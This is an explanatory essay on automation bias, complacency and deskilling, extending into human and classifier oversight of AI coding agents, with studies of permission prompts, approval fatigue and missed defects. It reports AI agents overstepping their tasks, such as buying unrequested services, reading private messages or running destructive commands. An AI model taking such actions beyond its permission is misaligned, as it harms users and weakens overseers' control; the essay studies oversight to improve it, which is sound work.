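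Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss events that a computer fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft either with or without a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but could be wrong. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

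Trained professionals also make such errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. A later study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than less experienced ones.

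Researchers disagree about why people follow automated advice when it is wrong. Skitka and her colleagues thought people rely on the advice to save effort, while others think the main cause is too much trust in the machine. In 2000, Skitka's group found only a weak relationship between believing that computers make better decisions and making these errors, known as errors of commission. In their earlier work, where the contradictory information was easy to see, such beliefs had strongly predicted compliance.

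In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same shift in attention. A person who trusts a system too much gives more of her attention to other tasks and less to the information that would reveal a failure. She may not look at it at all, or may look without taking it in. Because failures are rare, this neglect usually does no harm, and her experience gives her no reason to change. They also found that both complacency and automation bias affect experts and that practice alone does not remove them.

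Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two cases that the attentional account tends to treat as one. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without checking contradictory evidence that she could easily have seen. In strong automation bias, she knows about the contradictory evidence and follows the machine anyway. They treat the weak form as negligence, much like complacency, and the strong form as deferring to the machine instead of using one's own judgement. They exclude mistakes by people who had an unreasonable workload.

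The two forms need different remedies. A nurse who never looked at the patient may need a display that makes looking easier, but that won't help a nurse who saw that he was grey and sweating and still believed the monitor's normal reading. Still, if the monitor is usually right when its reading conflicts with what she sees, she should often believe it. Students in the 1999 experiment had no such reason to defer, since they knew that the gauges were always right. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because an ordinary record of errors doesn't show which form occurred. An investigator would have to know what the person looked at and what she understood.

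People also trust automation too little. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make errors reject its advice even though it performs better than they do. A campaign that only tells staff to distrust the monitor could therefore lead them to accept fewer of its mistakes but reject more of its correct advice.

### When checking rarely makes sense

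A supervisor can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this point in 2000, and *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with several things to watch has to divide her attention. If one of them almost never shows a problem, she should check it rarely, and she will then miss some of the problems it does show. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should first work out the best rate of checking, and call someone complacent only if she checks less often than that.

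The costs can be very large. Suppose a monitor misses one case in 10,000 and a nurse needs a minute to check each case. Even if her checks are perfect, she has to make 10,000 of them on average to find one miss, which takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. If she makes exactly 10,000 checks, there is still a 37% chance that she finds nothing. In general, a check is worth making when

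*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the monitor missed the case, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the miss, *L* is the value of catching it and *c* is the cost of the check. Measured in staff time, catching a miss would have to be worth more than 167 hours, or 333 hours if the checks find only half of the misses. A patient's life may well be worth that much, but the cost also includes whatever else the nurse could have done for other patients in the same time.

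This defence is strongest for very reliable systems. The ward's original monitor gave no alarm in 9,415 patient-hours and missed ten deteriorations in that time, so the nurse would need about 942 checks, or just under 16 hours, to find one it had missed. The better system in the 1993 experiment missed one malfunction in eight. If each check had taken a minute, people would have found a failure about every eight minutes. The 33% detection rate is therefore harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort, although a full assessment would also have to count any improvement in the volunteers' other tasks.

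*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the objection to an experiment of this kind. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and finds the one with the lowest penalty. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a strategy with a higher penalty than necessary, which seems consistent with complacency. However, their penalty fell over time, whereas growing complacency should have raised it.

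The same model is a problem for the simplest version of Moray and Inagaki's argument. The model's best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, while the nurse's best strategy above depends heavily on it. The best strategy evidently changes with the costs a model includes, so researchers have to justify those costs before they can say that anyone checks too often or too rarely.

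A second difficulty is that people need an accurate estimate of the failure rate to decide how much to check, and they get that estimate partly by checking. Suppose the monitor's miss rate rises tenfold, to one case in 1,000. A nurse who checks 20 cases a day would take 50 days on average to find the first miss. Until then, she would think her low rate of checking was justified.

Too little checking also does more damage when the monitor gets worse. Suppose nurses who look at patients regularly catch half the deteriorations the monitor misses, but only a tenth once they have come to rely on it.

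| | Caught by monitor | Total with regular checking | Total with little checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor as installed | 90 of 100 | 95 | 91 |
| After the slow-heart drug arrives | 78 of 100 | 89 | about 80 |

With the original monitor, the ward loses four detections in 100 by checking less, which it might reasonably accept to save the nurses' time. Once the new drug has made the monitor's limits unsuitable, the ward loses about nine in 100, and the staff can't tell from the number of alerts that they should start checking more again.

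To distinguish complacency from sensible sampling, researchers need to record how often people check the system, for example by tracking their eyes or logging which readings they open. They should work out the best checking rate beforehand from how often the system fails, how serious a miss would be and how demanding the other tasks are. They can then change one of these factors and see whether people respond. Someone who samples sensibly will check more when a miss becomes more serious or when they learn that the system has deteriorated. Complacency is the better explanation if they don't, or if they check less than the best rate despite having time to spare.

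Strong automation bias needs separate evidence, because the effort of checking can't explain why someone ignored a contradictory reading that was already in front of her.

### What explanations do and do not fix

People often propose that AI systems should explain their conclusions to the user. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations often make people accept a system more readily without helping them notice when it is wrong.

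Incorrect automated advice can lead to severe errors. In a study of 30 physicians reading heart traces, an incorrect automated diagnosis reduced cardiology fellows' accuracy from 85% to 42% and other physicians' from 86% to 27%. In another study, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
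|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap in the table probably comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Experience protected mainly against errors of commission, which here meant accepting too high a risk category. Errors of omission were similar in all three groups. In a separate study, people had more trouble noticing targets that an AI had missed than noticing its false alarms. Specialists may therefore be good at dismissing false alerts but poor at catching what the monitor misses.

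A system's explanations can fail because people treat them as further reasons to believe it. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas of a mammogram improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. However, the overall differences between the groups were not significant.

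Changing the amount of detail in the AI's explanations doesn't reliably help. Complex explanations gave people more to process, and very simple ones misled them most when the AI was wrong. When 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions, offering them several kinds of explanation did not significantly improve their ability to detect bad recommendations.

Explanations did reduce overreliance in a study where 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Romeo and Conti report the study's argument that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, and that they find an easy explanation most valuable when the task is hard. This agrees with the calculation above, since an explanation that makes checking easier makes it worth doing more often. On the ward, a display that shows the last blood sample beside the doubtful oxygen reading would probably help more than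 a paragraph about why the monitor raised an alert.

Better evidence supports making people think before they see or accept the answer. In an experiment where 199 people chose substitute ingredients for meals, some had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who only received an explanation, but they liked and trusted these designs less. Deciding first also has disadvantages. In a study of doctors reading heart traces and scans, some held on to their first opinion when the AI disagreed, and others became too trusting after it agreed with them.

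Telling people what can go wrong may also work better than telling them they are responsible. In a study of 93 people selecting job candidates, participants checked more thoroughly when they were warned about possible errors in the system. Emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect, much like the danger-zone briefing in Mackworth's experiment.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Participants tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought and to doubt advice that did not. In one study, they were more willing to follow a recommendation to end a teacher's contract when it fitted an ethnic stereotype. Romeo and Conti reply that this tendency can't explain why some experts follow wrong advice despite saying they distrust it. Both tendencies probably exist, and an organisation should test for both.

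The review can't be used to estimate how common automation bias is, because it includes only studies that focus on the problem, and those studies measured it in different ways on very different tasks. Each of its conclusions about remedies rests on only one or a few studies. That is still enough to suggest that an organisation should check whether explanations help staff catch more of the system's errors before counting them as a safeguard.

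### More automation and worse recovery

The problem tends to grow as the machine takes over more of the work. An automated monitor may only collect readings, or it may also interpret them, recommend a treatment or carry one out. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues (2014) examined these differences in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation clearly improved performance while the system worked, and it tended to reduce workload. People with more automation performed worse when it failed, and they also understood the current situation less well.

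The harm seemed most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. This is fairly good evidence for having a monitor report "oxygen falling, pulse normal" and leaving the treatment to the doctor. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise report that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action. Still, automation helps every day and rarely fails, so using less of it could do more harm overall. Eighteen experiments can't show which choice is better for a particular ward, because that depends on how often its system fails and how bad the results are.

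### Loss of skill

Poor recovery in a single session may reflect inattention rather than lost skill. To find out whether skill fades, researchers have to test people without the automation after they have used it for some time.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. For each period, it measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

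Before they began using the AI, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in procedures done without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the fall can't be explained by beginners who never learned to search unaided.

This is some of the most direct evidence that using AI could weaken an expert's unaided work, but the study was observational. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for, and other conditions at the centres, such as the number of daily examinations, may have changed over the same months. The study had no comparison centres without the AI. Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to acquire. Doctors may instead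 have searched less carefully when the AI was off because they had become used to its help, which might be easier to reverse. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly giving some centres the AI, testing all the doctors unaided, and then following them after the AI was withdrawn.

The specialists in the proposed division would keep practising on the cases the monitor refers, so they should lose less skill than an operator who only watches a screen. But they would see few ordinary cases. A cardiologist who sees only alarming heart traces gets less practice at recognising the normal variation she must compare them with. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators intervene least. Organisations can schedule periodic unaided work or simulator drills, though these take up some of the time that automation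 saves.

### Whether overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps. The paper claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than a person can study them. The supervisor starts to approve them by habit, does less of the underlying work, and gradually loses the ability to judge it. Meanwhile, the agents become more capable and their remaining errors harder to find.

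Tired overseers may also create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals such as whether people approve of the results. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim, and the developer counts that as success, training favours more plans of that kind, which makes careful review even less likely. This happens whenever developers treat approval as a measure of correct work, even if nobody intends it.

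Some parts of this argument have much more evidence behind them than others. Research on complacency and automation bias supports the claim that people supervise reliable systems poorly, at least when they have other tasks or checking is difficult. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early studies and first-hand accounts of developers who supervise coding agents. Other work they cite shows that people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them, so approval can be a poor measure of quality.

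The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite, as initial evidence, a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. These people may simply have been doing less mental work at the time, so the result does not show that they lost an ability. Writing an essay with AI is also different from overseeing an agent.

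The feedback loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. Each step is plausible, but they present no case in which researchers observed the whole sequence, where overseers get worse, their worse approvals enter training, and the resulting agent becomes harder to oversee. An organisation could break the loop without making anyone more alert, by keeping routine approvals out of the training data or comparing a sample of them with an independent check. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say that approval signals need such audits before developers can rely on them for training.

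They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for users' habits to keep up. The first point is convincing with regard to workload. The second is a forecast, and people may learn to supervise some routine kinds of agent well even as new kinds appear.

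Their slogan also combines two claims. The first is that people get worse at oversight during a long session. This agrees with the vigilance research, and a rest may reverse the decline. The second is that months of oversight make people worse at it even after a rest. To test the second claim, researchers would have to measure how many of an agent's errors rested overseers find at the start and again months later, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves. The colonoscopy study is the closest to this test of those described here, but its doctors still did the examinations themselves, with the AI as an aid.

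## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

AI coding agents let researchers compare human and automated review directly. A coding agent writes and changes software for a developer and runs commands on her computer. Some commands could delete data or expose passwords, so many agents first show a permission prompt, which the developer approves or refuses. A second program can judge the same command in her place, so a researcher can give both reviewers a dangerous command and count how often each one stops it.

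Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Anthropic wanted to know whether it could safely replace most permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, with a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

### One dangerous command per tester

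Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study measured their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

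The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Developers call this kind of decline approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people who keep clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the testers' result, because they approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A reviewer who took regular breaks might still miss most dangerous commands. The decline could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click through quickly may see more prompts than people who read them.

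### The detections a person adds

Even if people do worse than the classifier, an organisation may still want both checks. The benefit of adding human approval depends on how many harmful actions people stop that the classifier would have allowed. Anthropic reports that testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All commands |
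|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All commands | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%. In general, if *m* is the monitor's hit rate and *q* is the share of its misses that a person catches,

combined hit rate = *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*.

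The testers' overall hit rate of 13.6% is probably too high a value for *q*, because they did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught. If the two checks were independent, meaning that testers were equally likely to catch a command whether or not the classifier had missed it, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands looked harmless, so both checks missed them.

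Those six detections required people to review 1,053 sessions, each of which contained a dangerous command. Dangerous commands will be far rarer in real sessions, so each added detection would take more work. The effort could still be worthwhile if a single missed command might destroy a company's records. The company would need to compare human review with other ways of catching the 116 misses, such as a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

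The calculation assumes that a person reviews every command. A specialist who sees only blocked commands, like the one who sees only the ward's alerts, can't catch anything the monitor missed. She may also release some dangerous commands by mistake.

### What the experiment does not measure

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial interest in showing that it could remove the prompts. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests lead to unsafe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims. The testers were also not working on their own code. They might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment matters much, and so checked commands less carefully than a developer who could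 lose a year of work.

A more basic limit is that the experiment counted only hits, not false alarms. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100% despite being useless. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at one customer included at least one blocked action, but this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the classifier may block harmless actions, and may allow risky ones when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

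Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

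A smaller experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides better evidence on false alarms. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, which Yan called overreach, went beyond those tasks, for example by buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

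One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model reviewed the actions first, allowed 8 of them and referred 10 to the participant. The referrals were all 7 overreach actions and 3 required ones. The last row of this table shows what would have happened if the system had blocked all 10 referrals.

| | Overreach stopped | Required actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |
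| Model refers, person decides | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| System blocks every referral | 100% | 27.3% |

People approved most of the required actions that the model had referred to them, which made the assistant much more useful, but they also approved 46% of the overreaching actions. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a system whose errors are easy to reverse, but an organisation guarding against irreversible harm would probably prefer the option in the last row.

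Not all of these approvals were mistakes. More than 80% of participants in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted the call made. The call went beyond the assistant's task, but participants had the authority to allow it. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so approving them is harder to defend as a preference.

Yan's participants stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. They may have done so because they answered at most 18 prompts, because more than a third of the actions were overreach, or because each prompt explained the action in plain language. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered. Both used simulated work. When Yan's participants had to decide on all 18 actions, they took only about eight seconds per action on average.

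Yan also tested whether people would do better if they decided in advance. A third group wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions that these rules sent to them. This group stopped about 40% of overreach, less than the group that decided on each action individually. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why this group did worse. But it suggests that an instruction to ask a person shouldn't count as a safeguard until someone has measured what the person does when asked.

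### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That makes the approval rate much weaker evidence of reflexive clicking, because an attentive reviewer should also approve nearly everything when nearly everything is safe.

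Suppose two developers each see 10,000 approval prompts, 100 of them for dangerous commands, and each refuses 300. The first reads carefully and refuses 90 dangerous commands and 210 harmless ones. The second refuses at random, so she stops about 3 dangerous commands and 297 harmless ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first stops 90% of the dangerous commands and the second about 3%.

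OpenAI, which makes the rival coding agent Codex, reports that its automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it examines. Software doesn't get bored, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. The rate is informative only when someone knows which commands were dangerous, as in Anthropic's experiment.

Survey data provide some separate evidence that developers do not read every prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and about a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may overstate how careful they are, so the true figures could be worse. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat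 repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, so a manager who sees careful code review can't assume that the same person is checking the agent's actions. An action can do harm without leaving any trace in the finished code.

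Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Anthropic advises that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice may be sound, but these results suggest that high stakes alone don't make people check. The survey sample was not representative, and the results rely on developers' own accounts of what they did.

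The prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command's text but not its effect on the files. Even a rested, conscientious developer would have trouble with such a prompt. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, possibly because they were used to having something concrete to check.

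More prompts can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can have a worse outcome than one that refers five, because the extra referrals use up the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous commands in a short list but only 5% in a long list that includes every command. She would stop more dangerous commands with the short list as long as it contained at least 30% of them. She would still miss most of them in either case, so a shorter list would only partly solve the problem.

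### Refusing plans and refusing actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This fits the proposal that people should decide on aims and leave routine checks to machines. A developer knows what she wants the software to do and can check a plan against that. To judge a single command, she may need to know technical details that have little to do with her aim.

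Developers' reports about their own interventions suggest the same thing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% said it was because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. But risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, and developers can't report the ones they failed to notice.

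The 39% figure does not show that people rejected the right plans. Some rejected plans may have been better than what replaced them. Agents may produce poor plans far more often than dangerous commands, in which case people would reject more plans than commands even if they read both equally carefully. Rejecting a plan can also be a normal step in working it out, as when a developer sees the first version and realises she forgot to mention something.

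To find out, researchers could do for plans what Anthropic did for commands, by giving developers a mixture of sound plans and plans that conflict with a stated requirement, then counting how often they reject each kind. If developers rejected 39% of both, their reviews would be taking time without improving the work.

A refusal can also be hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A developer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may want it to keep that folder, or to stop reorganising her files altogether. If the tool records only that she refused, the agent may look for another way to do something she never wanted.

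### Checking the finished work

An organisation could stop asking for step-by-step approval and have people check the result instead. Reviewers then have more time and more to look at, but they can still miss serious faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a defect that passed those checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

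Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was about as high when they succeeded, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have shown which work needed further review.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect. Laziness did not cause most of the failures. In one task, the agent had to total each customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

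| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people did extra checks that were too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own code. They needed to know what could go wrong in this task, which is a reason to use a subject expert.

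The results for programming proficiency support that argument. Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, so even the advanced group missed more than two in five. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This suggests that the few seconds people usually give a permission prompt are not enough for this kind of checking. It doesn't prove that slower review finds more defects, because some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

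The experiment did not test an automated reviewer on the same defects, so it can't show whether one would have done better. Its tasks were short and artificial, and success ranged from 8% on one silent defect to 75% on another. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. The low-prevalence effect suggests that they would miss a larger share of defects if defects were rare.

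People may check more carefully for a short time after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, though it agrees with the research on complacency. If the effect is real, a reliable agent will seldom keep its reviewers alert in this way, because nearly all the work they see will be correct.

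## Judging unfamiliar situations

The proposal is to send specialists the cases that differ from those the monitor was built on. This assumes that people handle unfamiliar cases better than the monitor does. Whether they do depends on what makes the case unfamiliar. It may be rare but already known to medicine, it may look ordinary while a decisive fact is missing from the monitor's data, or it may be unlike anything anyone has seen before.

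People have no general advantage with rare but known cases. Suppose a dangerous drug reaction affects one patient in 50,000. A doctor who treats 1,000 new patients a year for 30 years has a 55% chance of never seeing it, while the records of ten million patients used to develop software would include about 200 examples. The software might still handle the reaction badly, for instance if its developers cared only about average accuracy, but the doctor's career has not prepared her any better.

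The man on the ward with the implanted pump is also a rare but known case, and here the doctor has the advantage. A cardiologist may have treated dozens of patients like him. She does better because she has experience that the machine lacks, not because she is good at judging new situations. A monitor built on a pump clinic's records might well match her.

### The broken leg

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave what became the standard example of a fact missing from a formula. A formula predicts, from things like a professor's age and habits, that he is 90% likely to go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs, so any sensible person who knew about the injury would ignore the prediction, without needing any special intuition.

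Meehl is better known for evidence that people should rarely overrule a formula. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical rules. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the rules were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the clinicians' information. The clinicians probably knew of a few exceptions like the broken leg, but they lost more accuracy on other cases than they gained on those.

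In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies of this kind on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical predictions. Kahneman and Klein give the results for these studies.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rule more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No difference | 65 | 48% |
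| People more accurate | 8 | 6% |

Grove and colleagues found that rules clearly outperformed experts in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Nearly half of the studies found no difference, so the results don't show that people are very bad at prediction, but they do mean that anyone who assumes an expert will beat a decent rule needs evidence for it. However, the studies compared accuracy over whole sets of cases, most of them presumably ordinary, so they can't show whether experts or rules do better on the few unusual ones.

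Inconsistency seems to explain much of the human disadvantage. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians used 11 personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how much weight each clinician usually gave to each score, then compared the clinician with the model on new cases. The model was almost always more accurate. Since it used only the clinician's usual weights, the clinician's departures from them must have done more harm than good.

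The same arithmetic applies to overruling a monitor. Suppose a yes-or-no rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its errors are broken legs. A specialist who reverses the rule in only those ten cases raises the score to 810. If she also reverses it in 90 cases where she has only a strong feeling, and these feelings are no better than chance, she spoils about 73 correct answers and fixes about 17 wrong ones. The score falls to about 755, below the rule's original 800.

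An organisation could ask specialists to name the fact that justifies each reversal of the monitor's decision, and check whether the monitor already had that fact. This would stop some bad reversals but also some good ones, because skilled people can't always say what they have noticed.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't describe how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and found a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

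Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on studies in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people such as these nurses and the commanders of fire crews. They wrote their joint paper expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly did not. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind. It can develop only if two conditions hold:

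- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
- The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback.

Both conditions, regularity and feedback, hold reasonably well for a nurse who has seen many sick infants and soon learns which of them had an infection. Long-term political forecasting lacks the regularity. Philip Tetlock's study found that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them and made his predictions come true.

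A truly new situation fails the learning condition by definition. Their paper gives the example of a crew facing a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of the building's structural supports. Klein had found that experienced commanders usually think of a single plausible option, imagine carrying it out, and change it if they foresee a problem. This works because they remember many similar fires. When they have no similar fire to draw on, an option still comes to mind, but they can't tell from how it feels that it is a guess.

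In an unfamiliar situation, an expert can still reason slowly from general knowledge. A cardiologist facing a device nobody has used before knows how blood flows and what the organs need, and could work out which readings to believe. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuition don't cover this kind of deliberate analysis. But the analysis takes time, which an emergency may not allow, and success with familiar cases is poor evidence that a person will be good at it.

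Experts may be more reliable at noticing that something is odd. Kahneman and Klein count recognising an anomalous situation as one of the signs of real expertise, as when a physician realises that a case fits no familiar category and begins deliberately searching for the diagnosis. By contrast, they say, people are poor at telling their own correct intuitions from faulty ones. Confidence often reflects how consistent a story is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make someone very sure. Asking specialists on a referral form how certain they are is therefore less useful than asking how many such cases they have handled and how soon they learned the results.

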